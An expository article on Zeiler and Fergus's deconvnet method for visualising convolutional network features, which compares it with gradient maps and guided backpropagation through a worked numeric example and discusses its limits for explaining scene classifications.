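# Deconvolutional visualisation of convolutional network features and its use in explaining scene classifications

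## Convolutional networks, scene classification and the origin of the method

Deconvolutional visualisation is a technique for examining convolutional neural networks, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to sort images into categories. It takes one number that a trained network has computed for an image and carries it back through the network's layers to produce another image. Researchers interpret this second image as the pattern that caused the number. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University introduced this use of deconvolution in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013, revised 2014). Others have since used such pictures both to describe what the parts of a network respond to and to explain the labels it gives photographs, including photographs of places such as bedrooms and beaches, although it is far from obvious that one kind of picture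 can serve both purposes.

### A photograph on its way through eight layers

Zeiler and Fergus examined a network based, with some changes, on the one in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012). That earlier network, now usually called AlexNet, established the field's reputation. In a 2012 competition, an entry that averaged several such networks left the correct label out of its five best guesses for 15.3% of test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

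A convolutional network receives a colour photograph of a bedroom, cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. In Zeiler and Fergus's version, the first layer has 96 filters, each a block of 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 learned weights. The network places a filter over a patch of the photograph, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight, and adds up the products. Repeating this calculation across the image, moving the filter two pixels at a time, is called convolution. Each filter produces a 110 by 110 grid of outputs called a feature map. Each element of the grid is a unit (many authors write "neuron"), and its value for a given image is its activation. Because each filter uses the same weights at every position, the layer needs only about 14,000 weights to compute more than a million activations.

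A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Next, max pooling shrinks each feature map to 55 by 55 values by keeping only the largest value in each 3-by-3 region. A further step, contrast normalisation, rescales the values across feature maps. Hadji and Wildes (2018) explain in their review, *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, that pooling makes the network less sensitive to small shifts in position. Pooling also lets later layers draw on larger portions of the image.

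The second layer applies 256 filters to the 96 pooled maps, and layers three to five repeat the pattern with 384, 384 and 256 filters. A unit's receptive field is the part of the photograph that can affect it. Calculated from the layer sizes, the receptive field is 7 pixels across in layer 1, 27 in layer 2, 75 in layer 3, 107 in layer 4 and 139 in layer 5. A first-layer unit can therefore respond to part of a pillow's edge, and a fifth-layer unit to most of a bed. Hadji and Wildes repeat the common view that successive layers detect edges, then parts, then whole objects. They also remark that empirical studies of trained networks had so far been largely limited to visualisations.

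After its last pooling step, the fifth layer outputs 256 maps of 6 by 6, or 9,216 numbers. Layers six and seven are fully connected, with 4,096 units each. Every unit takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer, instead of sliding a filter over a grid. The eighth layer gives one number per category, called the class score or logit. The softmax function turns the scores S into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(Sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ). The probability of "bedroom" can fall while its score stays the same if the score for "hotel room" rises, so it matters whether an explanation is about the score or the probability.

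Much of what follows compares the projection with a gradient. The gradient of an output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It is positive if brightening the pixel raises the output and negative if brightening lowers it. A network has such gradients because it computes a differentiable function of its input, as Krizhevsky and colleagues put it in their slides. One backward pass gives the gradient for all 150,528 numbers in the photograph. During this pass, the signal passes a ReLU only where the ReLU's input was positive, and it passes a max-pooling step only to the position that held the largest value. Training uses the same backward calculation to find gradients with respect to the weights instead of the pixels. The pixel gradients can be displayed as an image called a gradient map, which most papers call a saliency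 map. The map shows only the effect of slight changes, so a score might barely change if the bed were dimmed a little and still fall sharply if the bed were removed.

### Objects and places

A network of this design can learn any set of labels, with only the number of outputs in the last layer needing to change. Most early work used ImageNet, whose labels mostly name objects, such as a breed of dog, a police van or a keyboard. In scene classification, the labels name types of place, which are harder to point to in a photograph. A bedroom is a certain arrangement of a bed and perhaps a lamp and a window, so it cannot be outlined the way a dog can.

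Object and scene labels can differ in meaning even when they use the same word. *Places* (2016), which describes the largest collection of scene photographs of its time, gives the example of "elevator". ImageNet treats an elevator as an object, while the Places collection has separate categories for its door, its interior and the lobby in front of it, depending on where the observer stands. The collection also separates indoor and outdoor ice rinks, because people use them slightly differently.

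The category list came from SUN, short for Scene UNderstanding. Its makers selected some 70,000 words and terms that could complete a phrase such as "I am in a place", then merged synonyms to leave about 900 categories. SUN397 is the subset commonly used as a benchmark.

| Dataset | Labels | Categories | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, as of 2012 | mostly objects | about 22,000 | over 15 million |
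| ImageNet competition set | mostly objects | 1,000 | about 1.2 million for training |
| SUN397 | places | 397 | about 109,000 |
| Places205 | places | 205 | about 2.5 million |
| Places365-Standard | places | 365 | about 1.8 million for training |
| Places, complete | places | 434 | about 10.6 million |

*Places* reports a comparison that bears on whether scene classification needs different features from object recognition or only different labels. AlexNet trained on Places205 ranked the correct category first for 50.0% of test photographs. A linear classifier using features that AlexNet had learned on ImageNet did so for 40.8%, so object features are already quite useful for classifying scenes. The gap is weak evidence that scenes need different features, because some of it surely comes from the linear classifier's fixed features and smaller training sample.

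In the same experiments, the best baseline network on Places365 classified about 55% of images correctly with its first guess and 85% within five guesses. *Places* attributes part of the shortfall to the labels, because people use different terms for the same environment and one photograph may show parts of several. Anyone explaining a scene classifier's mistakes therefore has to consider that an answer marked wrong may describe the scene fairly.

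### Why only the first layer can be viewed directly

AlexNet has 60 million learned weights, and only a small fraction of them make sense as pictures. Each first-layer filter has three planes of weights, which correspond to red, green and blue, so it can be printed as a small colour image. This image shows the pattern the filter responds to most strongly, because among all patches with the same total energy (the sum of squared pixel values), the one proportional to the filter produces the largest output. Krizhevsky and colleagues printed their 96 first-layer filters and found stripes of various widths and orientations, and coloured blobs.

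Second-layer filters cannot be displayed as colour images, as first-layer filters can. In the network of Zeiler and Fergus, each second-layer filter has 96 planes, which correspond to the feature maps below it rather than to colours. Multiplying the filters together does not get back to pixels either, because the ReLU and max pooling between them discard information. Many different image patches produce the same second-layer activation, so no single picture defines the pattern for a unit.

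Zeiler and Fergus reviewed earlier methods for finding what a unit responds to. One method adjusts an image's pixels by repeated gradient steps until the unit's activation peaks. It needs a carefully chosen starting image and yields one optimum, without showing which variations leave the activation unchanged. Measuring the curvature around that optimum recovers a little of this information, but the variation in higher layers is too complicated for such an approximation. Another method collects the photographs that activate a unit most and crops the relevant patches. These crops are real data, but they also include parts of the patch that had no effect on the unit.

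### From feature learner to probe

The tool that Zeiler and Fergus brought to the problem came from a different line of work. Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *Deconvolutional Networks*, wanted to learn useful features from photographs without any labels. An ordinary convolutional network goes from the image up to the feature maps. Their model goes the other way and builds an image y, or one colour channel of it, as a sum of feature maps z convolved with filters f:

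y ≈ z₁∗f₁ + z₂∗f₂ + … + zₖ∗fₖ

Both the maps and the filters are unknown at the outset, and even with the filters fixed there are far more unknowns than pixels. To single out one solution, the model minimises a cost with two parts:

(λ/2) ‖z₁∗f₁ + … + zₖ∗fₖ − y‖² + |z₁| + … + |zₖ|

The squared term penalises reconstruction error. The rest penalises activity in the maps, so that most of their entries end up at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Learning alternates between finding the best maps for the current filters and improving the filters for the current maps. Each added layer takes the maps of the layer below as its input image.

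When trained on small photographs of fruit and vegetables or of city streets, the model learned oriented stripes in its first layer, corners, curves and T-junctions in its second, and boxes and groups of parallel lines in its third. Zeiler acknowledged in his thesis, *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2014), that the higher layers of this version did not represent object parts or whole objects.

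In *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*, Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011) changed the earlier model in two ways. They added max pooling between the layers and recorded the position of each maximum. These positions, called switches, determine where each value is placed during reconstruction. They also trained every layer to reconstruct the original pixels instead of only the layer beneath it. With four layers and 3,060 training images, the top-layer features now looked like fairly complete objects.

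The 2011 model already contains most of the later visualisation method. To see what a feature map had learned, Zeiler and his co-authors took its largest activation over the training set and projected it down to pixels, using the switches of the image it came from. Zeiler reports that projections from the same fourth-layer feature map gave quite different pictures for different images, including faces, a cougar and a sunflower, because the switches changed while the filters stayed the same. He saw this as a strength, since it let a simple model cover a wide variety of shapes. It also means that part of each picture comes from the particular photograph, which is relevant to later criticism of the method.

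In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus took this downward path without its learning procedure and applied it to a network already trained to classify. They call the reversed network a deconvnet. It is not trained itself, but uses the classifier's filters and the switches from one forward pass. I think something was lost in this change, though few accounts discuss it at length.

The 2010 and 2011 models learned their filters so that the downward path would reproduce the image. A classifier's filters are not trained for this, so they are not guaranteed to reconstruct anything when run in reverse. The 2013 text said the transposed filters were used "to invert" the convolution, but in the 2014 text Zeiler and Fergus wrote more cautiously that they were used "to approximately invert" it.

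### What "deconvolution" means here

The word "deconvolution" causes confusion because it refers to different operations in neighbouring fields. In signal processing, it means recovering a sharp image from a blurred one, which is the sharp image convolved with some filter. The 2010 model follows this usage. Zeiler and colleagues describe the search for feature maps as a deconvolution problem and borrowed algorithms from image deblurring to solve it.

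Networks that outline objects in an image, or that generate images, often contain another kind of "deconvolution" layer, more precisely called transposed convolution. This layer spreads each input value over a patch of a larger grid, weighted by a filter, and adds up the overlaps. It can restore the size of a signal that a convolution has shrunk, but it does not invert the convolution. For example, sliding the filter (1, 2) along the signal (0, 3, 0) gives 6 and 3. Spreading these back with the same weights gives (6, 12) and (3, 6), which overlap in the middle and add up to (6, 15, 6). The result has the same length and peak position as the original signal, but different values.

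Zeiler and Fergus's projection is a full backward pass through a trained classifier and does not solve a deblurring problem. The pass uses transposed convolution with the classifier's weights, the switches, and a ReLU at every layer.

### Describing a feature and explaining a decision

According to its abstract, the 2013 paper's visualisation method gives insight into both the intermediate features and the operation of the classifier. These are separate matters, because a unit's features are identified from its responses across many images, while the explanation of a photograph's label concerns only that photograph and one class score.

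The last layer makes the gap easy to see. The score for "bedroom" is a weighted sum of the activations a in layer seven, plus a constant:

S = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆a₄₀₉₆ + b

Suppose one of these units responds to lampshades and is highly active for the bedroom photograph. If its weight for "bedroom" is close to zero, even a perfect picture of what activates it does not explain the label. If the weight is negative, the lampshade counted against "bedroom". The same holds for a unit in layer five, but its influence passes through two more layers and is harder to trace.

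Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of a photograph of a car with a grey square and recorded the effects. The strongest feature map in layer five responded to the text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest feature map responded to faces while the correct label depended on a dog, which they attributed to the classifier's use of many feature maps at once. An explanation is called faithful if it reflects what the network's output depends on. By that standard, a projection of the text would be a poor explanation of the car's label, even if it accurately showed what the feature map responds to.

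## How an activation is projected back to pixels

Suppose the bedroom photograph strongly activates a unit in layer five, and a researcher wants to see the pattern responsible. Zeiler and Fergus's procedure for doing this can be summarised in six steps.

1. Run the photograph through the network and record the switches, the position of the largest value in each max-pooling region.
2. Keep the chosen activation and set all others in its layer to zero.
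3. Unpool: put each value back at the position its switch gives, and fill the rest of the larger grid with zeros.
4. Rectify: set negative values to zero.
5. Filter: spread each remaining value over the layer below, using the weights that connect the two layers in the forward pass. In practice a program flips each filter vertically and horizontally and convolves with it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each lower layer, leaving out the unpooling where a layer has no pooling, until the result has the height, width and three colour channels of the photograph.

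For a unit in layer five, step 2 sets 9,215 of the 9,216 pooled activations to zero. Unpooling puts the remaining one into a 13 by 13 map. The unit's filter, with 3 × 3 × 384 weights, then spreads it over a 3 by 3 patch in each of layer four's 384 maps, giving 3,456 values. Layers four and three have no pooling, so the signal only needs rectifying and filtering there, and the patch grows to 5 by 5 and then 7 by 7 positions. Below that, the switches of layers two and one place the values where the maxima lay in this photograph. The finished projection is zero outside the unit's receptive field.

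### What the backward steps lose

None of these steps is a true inverse of the forward step it replaces. The switches record where the largest value in each region was, but nothing about the other values. In layer one, pooling reduces 12,100 positions per map to 3,025, so at least three quarters of the positions receive zero in the backward pass, whatever they held in the forward pass. The regions also overlap, so one position can hold the maximum of several regions. In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi wrote the reversed layers as formulas, and in their version such a position receives the sum of the values returned to it.

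The filtering step reuses the weights but drops the constant that the forward pass adds to each weighted sum. It also doesn't restore the original values, for the reason illustrated earlier with the filter (1, 2). The backward pass has no counterpart to contrast normalisation. This omission seems harmless, since Mahendran and Vedaldi found that it had little effect on pictures from AlexNet.

Rectification is harder to justify. Zeiler and Fergus reason that the forward ReLU makes every feature map non-negative, so a valid reconstruction of a feature map should be non-negative too. Their argument treats the backward signal as an estimate of the lower layer's activations. The signal can also be interpreted as how much each lower activation raises or lowers the chosen one. Negative values are then valid, and rectification removes the contributions that lowered the chosen activation.

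Zeiler and Fergus acknowledge one general shortcoming, that a projection shows a single activation and leaves out the layer's joint activity. Adding up separate projections does not recover that joint activity. If one activation sends +2 to a lower unit and another sends −2, the signals cancel when projected together. When they are projected separately, rectification removes the −2 and keeps the +2, so the sum of the two pictures contains something that the joint picture would not.

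### Three rules for the ReLU

The gradient map and guided backpropagation, a later variant, differ from the deconvnet mainly in what they do at step 4. Let y be the value that entered a ReLU on the way up, R the signal that arrives at the same ReLU on the way down, and T the signal that continues to the layer below. The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, put all three rules into a common notation, which amounts to this:

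- gradient map: T = R · 1[y > 0]
- deconvnet: T = R · 1[R > 0]
- guided backpropagation: T = R · 1[y > 0] · 1[R > 0]

The gradient map blocks the signal at units that were inactive for the photograph. The deconvnet blocks negative signals, whether or not the unit was active. Guided backpropagation blocks the signal in either case.

| Unit in the forward pass | Backward signal | Gradient map | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
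|---|---|---|---|---|
| active (y > 0) | positive | passes | passes | passes |
| active (y > 0) | negative | passes | blocked | blocked |
| inactive (y ≤ 0) | positive | blocked | passes | blocked |
| inactive (y ≤ 0) | negative | blocked | blocked | blocked |

The rules also differ in their bottleneck information, Mahendran and Vedaldi's term for the information that the backward pass reuses from the forward pass. The deconvnet reuses only the switches, while the gradient map and guided backpropagation also reuse the ReLU masks, which mark the units that were active.

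Zeiler and Fergus report in a footnote that they also tried the gradient's rule, which uses the forward mask in place of their own rectification, and that the resulting pictures were "significantly less clear". This is a reason to prefer the deconvnet's pictures for viewing, but it doesn't show which picture better reflects what the unit's output depends on.

### Why the methods otherwise coincide

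A month after the deconvnet appeared, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) compared it with the gradient, one type of layer at a time. The argument needs only the chain rule. Let f be the activation or score under study, X the input of a layer and Y its output.

In a convolutional layer, each output is a weighted sum of inputs, so brightening one input changes each output in proportion to the weight between them. To find the effect on f, one multiplies the derivative of f at every output by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. Written for the whole layer, with K for the filter, K̂ for its flipped copy and ⋆ for convolution, this is

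∂f/∂X = ∂f/∂Y ⋆ K̂

which is the deconvnet's filtering step. In a max-pooling layer, the derivative goes entirely to the position of the maximum, exactly as in unpooling with switches.

The remaining layer is the ReLU, which the two procedures handle differently. Backpropagation passes the signal back only where the forward input was positive, whereas the deconvnet passes it back only where the backward signal itself is positive. Simonyan and colleagues concluded that the procedures are otherwise equivalent. Zeiler and Fergus made much the same comparison in 2014, but listed contrast normalisation as a further difference because a true gradient would pass through it.

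The three rules agree in two special cases. For a unit in layer one, the backward signal meets only that unit's own ReLU, where the forward value and the signal are both positive, so all three rules return the filter itself, multiplied by the starting value. In a purely linear network, as Nie and colleagues point out, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation both reduce to the gradient. In a deep network, however, the signal passes through a ReLU at every layer, and a small difference in the rule can add up to a very different picture.

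### An example small enough to do by hand

In a small example, the photograph is one row of seven pixels, (0, 2, 1, 0, 3, 4, 6), and the network has a single filter, (1, −1). The filter subtracts each pixel from the one to its left, so it responds where brightness falls from left to right. Its six responses are (−2, 1, 1, −3, −1, −2). The ReLU turns them into (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and pooling in pairs gives (1, 1, 0). The switches are at positions 2, 3 and 5. The third is at 5 because the last pair holds two zeros, and by convention a tie goes to the first position.

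Output A has the weights (2, −1, 1), so its score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1. A fall in brightness on the left raises the score, and one in the middle lowers it. A fall on the right would also raise it, but there is none here.

The explanation of A starts from 1 at the output. The weights turn this into (2, −1, 1), and unpooling places those values at positions 2, 3 and 5. The methods differ only after this step.

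| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter response y | −2 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Signal R after unpooling | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| T, gradient map | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T, deconvnet | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| T, guided backpropagation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Filtering then spreads each value v over two neighbouring pixels as v and −v. The deconvnet's 2 at position 2 becomes 2 and −2 at pixels 2 and 3, and its 1 at position 5 becomes 1 and −1 at pixels 5 and 6. The second output, B, has weights (1, −3, 0.5) and a score of −2, and the same steps produce its pictures.

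| Method | Output A, score 1 | Output B, score −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | (0, 2, −3, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, −4, 3, 0, 0, 0) |
| Deconvnet | (0, 2, −2, 0, 1, −1, 0) | (0, 1, −1, 0, 0.5, −0.5, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |

Brightening pixel 3 from 1 to 1.1 shrinks the left-hand fall to 0.9 and enlarges the middle one to 1.1, so A's score drops from 1 to 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7. This drop of 0.3 is three times the change in the pixel, which matches the gradient of −3. The other two pictures have −2 at this pixel because rectification removed the middle fall, whose weight in A's score is negative.

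The deconvnet's picture of A also contains a fall in brightness at pixels 5 and 6, where the photograph gets brighter, from 3 to 4. The fall appears because of the tie. Nothing in the last pair was active, but its switch still records a position, and the deconvnet uses that position whether or not the unit there was active. A's weights favour this pattern, since raising pixel 5 from 3 to 5 would create such a fall and lift A's score to 2, but it was not part of the pattern that caused the score of 1.

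Output B shows a more serious problem. Its score is negative because of the heavy weight on the middle fall, and rectification removes that weight. Under both the deconvnet and guided backpropagation, B's picture is therefore A's picture with every value halved, and the two become identical once a program stretches them to the same contrast. A viewer could not tell from them which output the photograph supports and which it counts against. The gradient maps do differ. Because this network has no constants, multiplying each gradient by the pixels and adding up the results gives the scores, 1 and −2. The same calculation with the deconvnet's picture for B gives 0.5.

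I chose the weights to produce a collision, so the example proves only that such a collision is possible. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks behave this way, and I discuss this question later.

### Choosing where to start

The same photograph yields very different pictures depending on where the backward pass begins. The picture grows with the receptive field, and can cover the whole photograph when the pass begins at a class score. Mahendran and Vedaldi stress that this extent depends on the architecture, not on the learned weights or the photograph. A small, well-placed patch from layer five therefore does not show that the method has located an object.

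Zeiler and Fergus projected from feature maps in the convolutional layers, usually starting from the strongest activation in a map. Simonyan and colleagues started their gradient maps from class scores and counted this as an advantage of the gradient. The deconvnet can also start from class scores, because it can reverse a fully connected layer with the transposed weight matrix. Nie and colleagues later ran it this way, as did Mahendran and Vedaldi.

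When the projection starts from the "bedroom" score, the first backward step assigns each unit in layer seven its weight for "bedroom". In the deconvnet and in guided backpropagation, the ReLU then removes every unit with a negative weight. If a unit that responds to lampshades counts against "bedroom", for example, its effect does not appear in the final picture.

Researchers generally prefer the class score to the softmax probability, since the probability also depends on the scores of other classes. Simonyan and colleagues tried both when generating images to maximise a class, and found the results for the probability visually weak. The choice also affects projections. If the backward pass starts from the probability p of "bedroom", the softmax passes p(1 − p) to the "bedroom" score and −p·q to the score of each other class, where q is that class's probability. The weights of "hotel room"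 then enter with a minus sign, so the picture shows what separates the two classes.

This is easy to overlook. Captum, a library of explanation methods for the machine-learning framework PyTorch, includes the deconvnet. The usage example in Captum's *Deconvolution* has a classifier that returns probabilities, so anyone who follows it with a network that ends in a softmax will get an explanation of the probability.

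The starting value also matters, but only for class scores. A gradient starts from 1, whereas Zeiler and Fergus start from the activation's own value. For a positive activation, this changes only the overall brightness. But output B in the example has a score of −2, and starting from −2 reverses every sign at the first step, so the signal after the weights is (−2, 6, −1). The deconvnet now keeps only the middle value and gives (0, 0, 6, −6, 0, 0, 0), which shows the one feature that counted against B. This reversal never happens with hidden units, because a unit after a ReLU cannot be negative.

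### Turning the numbers into a visible image

Each of these methods outputs an array of positive and negative numbers, most of them small. A screen can only show brightness between zero and a maximum, so the numbers must be converted for display. The conversion method varies.

For each pixel, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest magnitude among the three colour channels, which gives a grey image without signs. For A in the example, that leaves (0, 2, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0), and a viewer can no longer see that brightening pixel 3 would lower the score. They also averaged the maps from ten crops and reflections of each photograph, so their published maps are smoother than a map from a single backward pass would be.

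Mahendran and Vedaldi scaled each value by the 0.5% quantile of the picture's values, then passed it through an S-shaped function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Zero becomes mid-grey, and a few extreme values can no longer darken the rest of the picture. Zeiler and Fergus say they artificially enhanced the colour contrast in their figure of features changing during training.

Another convention is to overlay the result on the photograph as a heat map. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe the popular version, which scales the values to between 0 and 1 and colours them from blue through yellow-green to red.

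When each picture is scaled by its own values, brightness can be compared only within that picture. A unit that barely responded can look as vivid as one that responded strongly, and a score of −2 can look like a score of 1. Stretching the contrast also affects the pattern's apparent shape. In a network with random weights, Mahendran and Vedaldi found that rescaling the intensities revealed faint values across the whole receptive field, where the ordinary display had suggested a more compact pattern. Published projections would be easier to assess if they included the activation and the scale factor.

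### Networks without max pooling

The deconvnet receives all its information about the photograph through the switches. A network without max pooling has no switches, so the deconvnet produces the same pattern for a given unit whatever the photograph, apart from overall brightness. This pattern may still describe the unit, but it cannot explain anything about a particular photograph.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) encountered this limit in *Striving for Simplicity*. They had trained an ImageNet classifier with twelve convolutional layers that shrinks its feature maps by moving some filters two or more pixels at a time, instead of using max pooling. Its top prediction was wrong for 41.2% of validation images, compared with 40.7% for AlexNet, so giving up max pooling had reduced accuracy only slightly.

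In the lowest three layers, the deconvnet produced clear patterns without using a photograph. Oriented stripes like those in AlexNet's first layer appeared only in the third. In higher layers, the deconvnet did not produce sharp, recognisable structure. Springenberg and colleagues attribute this to invariance. A low-level unit responds to roughly one pattern, which a backward pass can reproduce. Because a high-level unit responds to many different images that no single picture can represent, the backward pass needs a particular photograph to determine which pattern to reconstruct.

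Guided backpropagation therefore adds the forward ReLU mask to the deconvnet's rule, so that the pattern of active units substitutes for the missing switches. It differs from the plain gradient by also applying the deconvnet's backward mask, which is meant to block signals from units that lower the activation under study.

To compare the methods on equal terms, Springenberg and colleagues replaced the strided steps of the trained network with 2 by 2 max pooling, which supplied switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches. The deconvnet failed completely without them and did poorly even with them, but the researchers acknowledge that it may have been at a disadvantage because the network had not been trained with max pooling. As a control, they used a standard network trained with max pooling, and guided backpropagation again gave the cleaner pictures. This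 evidence comes from looking at a few images, and it shows that guided backpropagation gives sharper pictures but not whether those pictures are more faithful.

Another way to do without switches is to return each value to the centre of its pooling region. Mahendran and Vedaldi included this method when they compared the sharpness of eight combinations of pooling and ReLU rules.

### Residual networks and vision transformers

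In a residual network, each block adds its input to its output and so computes X + F(X), where F is a few convolutional layers. Going backwards, the signal splits into two copies at the addition. One travels through F and its ReLUs, the other takes the shortcut unchanged, and the two are added at the start of the block. After training, batch normalisation only multiplies and shifts values, so reversing it is no harder than reversing a convolution. Mahendran and Vedaldi list residual networks among the architectures their reversed layers cover.

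The method may not produce a useful picture even when it can be run. The standard residual networks have one max-pooling layer, near the input, and shrink their maps by strided convolution after that. The deconvnet therefore has switches from only that layer, and the findings of Springenberg and colleagues suggest that it would do badly in the upper layers.

Published examples tend to use guided backpropagation instead. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied it to AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and the residual network ResNet-101. They observed that networks with lower error rates gave more sharply focused pictures for photographs of a wombat and a space shuttle. Two photographs are weak evidence for this, and the networks also differ in depth and pooling. Ayyar and colleagues tested guided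 backpropagation on ResNet34 with a photograph from a collection of architectural styles. They found that it marked fewer pixels as important than the plain gradient did and was slightly sharper.

Vision transformers pose a more basic difficulty. A transformer cuts the photograph into patches and combines information from them by attention, which computes for each image how strongly each patch should influence the others. The usual design has no max pooling, so there are no switches to record. It also replaces the ReLU with a smooth function called GELU, which gives no on-or-off mask. Because GELU's output can be slightly negative, the argument that a reconstructed activation must not be negative no longer applies. A programmer could still set negative backward signals to zero at each GELU, but this would be a new method that needs its own justification.

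### Software that still offers the method

Software libraries implement both the deconvnet and guided backpropagation by modifying the gradient calculation. Captum computes an ordinary gradient and changes the rule only at the ReLUs, and Facebook's TorchRay implements the deconvnet the same way. This avoids the need to write a reversed network, but it differs slightly from the 2013 procedure. For example, Captum uses the true derivative of a contrast normalisation layer, whereas Zeiler and Fergus skipped the layer.

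Captum's package page for version 0.9.0, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, lists deconvolution and guided backpropagation, each with one form for network outputs and another for single hidden units. Anaconda's *captum* record shows an update on 17 April 2026, so the method remains available in current software. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists relatively high resolution among the main strengths of the two methods, but notes that they fail the sensitivity axiom. This axiom requires, roughly, that an input should receive a non-zero value if changing it alters the output. In the worked example, guided backpropagation violates the axiom by giving pixel 5 a value of zero, although raising that pixel far enough doubles A's score.

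Captum changes the backward rule only at ReLUs that the programmer has declared as separate modules of the network. If the programmer wrote a ReLU as a function call instead, the network computes the same scores but the change does not take effect, and the documentation includes a warning about this. A vision transformer with GELU has no ReLU modules to change, so Captum returns the plain gradient under the name "Deconvolution". It displays its standard notice that it is setting hooks on ReLU activations and gives no error.

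## What projections of the strongest activations were taken to show

Zeiler and Fergus used the deconvnet mainly to describe features. They took a random subset of feature maps from layers two to five of their trained network and found each map's nine strongest activations across the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set. They projected each activation separately and printed the projections beside the corresponding patches of the photographs.

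*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* shows nine projections for each feature map because a single one cannot show how much a pattern may vary and still excite the map. The paper describes this display as a non-parametric view of the map's invariance, because it uses real examples instead of fitting a formula to the map's responses. It also warns that the projections are not samples from the model, since the procedure does not generate new images.

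### From corners to whole dogs

| Layer | What Zeiler and Fergus saw | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | corners, and edges combined with colours | none named |
| 3 | textures | mesh patterns, text |
| 4 | parts typical of certain classes | dog faces, birds' legs |
| 5 | whole objects in varied poses | keyboards, dogs |

This is the progression from edges to parts to objects that Hadji and Wildes describe as the common view. The maps shown were a random subset, so they were not selected for clear pictures, although the examples named in the text were chosen.

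Some of the progression follows from the architecture. A layer-two unit receives input from a region only 27 pixels across, so its projection could not show a dog filling half the photograph, whatever the network had learned. But receptive field size does not explain why a layer-five map responds to dogs rather than to some large texture, so this part of the finding reflects what the network learned.

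Zeiler and Fergus also had evidence for the hierarchy that did not depend on the visualisations. They kept the trained layers fixed and used each layer's features separately to train a linear classifier on Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs. Accuracy rose from 24.6% with layer-one features to 51.3% with layer four, 65.6% with layer five and 71.7% with layer seven. Higher layers therefore separate object classes better, but these figures don't establish that the middle layers represent parts of objects.

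"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" tested the claim that invariance increases with depth by shifting, rotating and rescaling five photographs and measuring how much the features changed. Small changes to the photographs had a large effect on layer one and a much weaker one on layer seven. The network's output was stable under shifts and rescaling but generally not under rotation. The nine-image display could not have revealed this limit, because it includes only poses that strongly activated the feature.

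### The grass example

The nine patches are in the display because they excite the map strongly. If all nine contain dogs, they already have something in common, and so will the pictures produced by any procedure that preserves some of their outlines. The projection is useful only if it separates the part of each patch that excited the map from the rest.

Zeiler and Fergus argue that their projections reveal more than the image patches other researchers had displayed. Their best example is a feature map in layer five whose nine patches seem to have little in common. The projections show the grass in the background, not the objects in front of it. Someone who saw only the patches would probably have looked for a similarity among the objects.

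The example also fits poorly with the idea that layer five represents whole objects, since this map apparently responds to a texture. However, "grass" is the viewer's interpretation, and the map might respond to anything green with fine vertical lines. Testing it on photographs of empty lawns, and of the same objects on sand, would help to show whether it responds to grass specifically. Zeiler and Fergus did not report such a test for this map. For general validation, they relied on experiments in which they covered parts of other photographs.

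They also claim that the projections implicitly show which parts of an image are discriminative, because the network was trained to discriminate between classes. This doesn't follow for a single feature map, because that map may contribute as little to the class score as the lampshade unit described earlier.

### Features during training

Zeiler and Fergus also used this procedure to show how the network's features changed during training. They projected a feature map's strongest activation over the whole training set at epochs 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 64, where an epoch is one pass through the 1.3 million training photographs. The pictures settled within a few epochs in the lower layers, but clear features developed in the upper layers only after 40 to 50 epochs. Zeiler and Fergus took this as a reason to train networks until they have fully converged. Their own training took 70 epochs,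 or about twelve days on one graphics card.

The series is hard to interpret because the filters change between pictures, and the photograph that activates the map most strongly may change too. Zeiler and Fergus attribute the sudden jumps in appearance to a change of photograph. If two photographs activate a map almost equally, a very small change in the map could therefore produce a completely different picture. The published series also has no pictures between epochs 40 and 64, so readers cannot use it to check the figure of 40 to 50 epochs.

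*SVCCA* (2017) provides independent support for the general order. It did not use projections but compared the activations of layers with the method it is named after. It reports that layers nearer the input settle into their final form earlier, with the exception of the very top layers. In a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, freezing the lower layers partway through training saved computation and improved performance on new images, which suggests that those layers had little left to learn.

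### A diagnosis of the 2012 network

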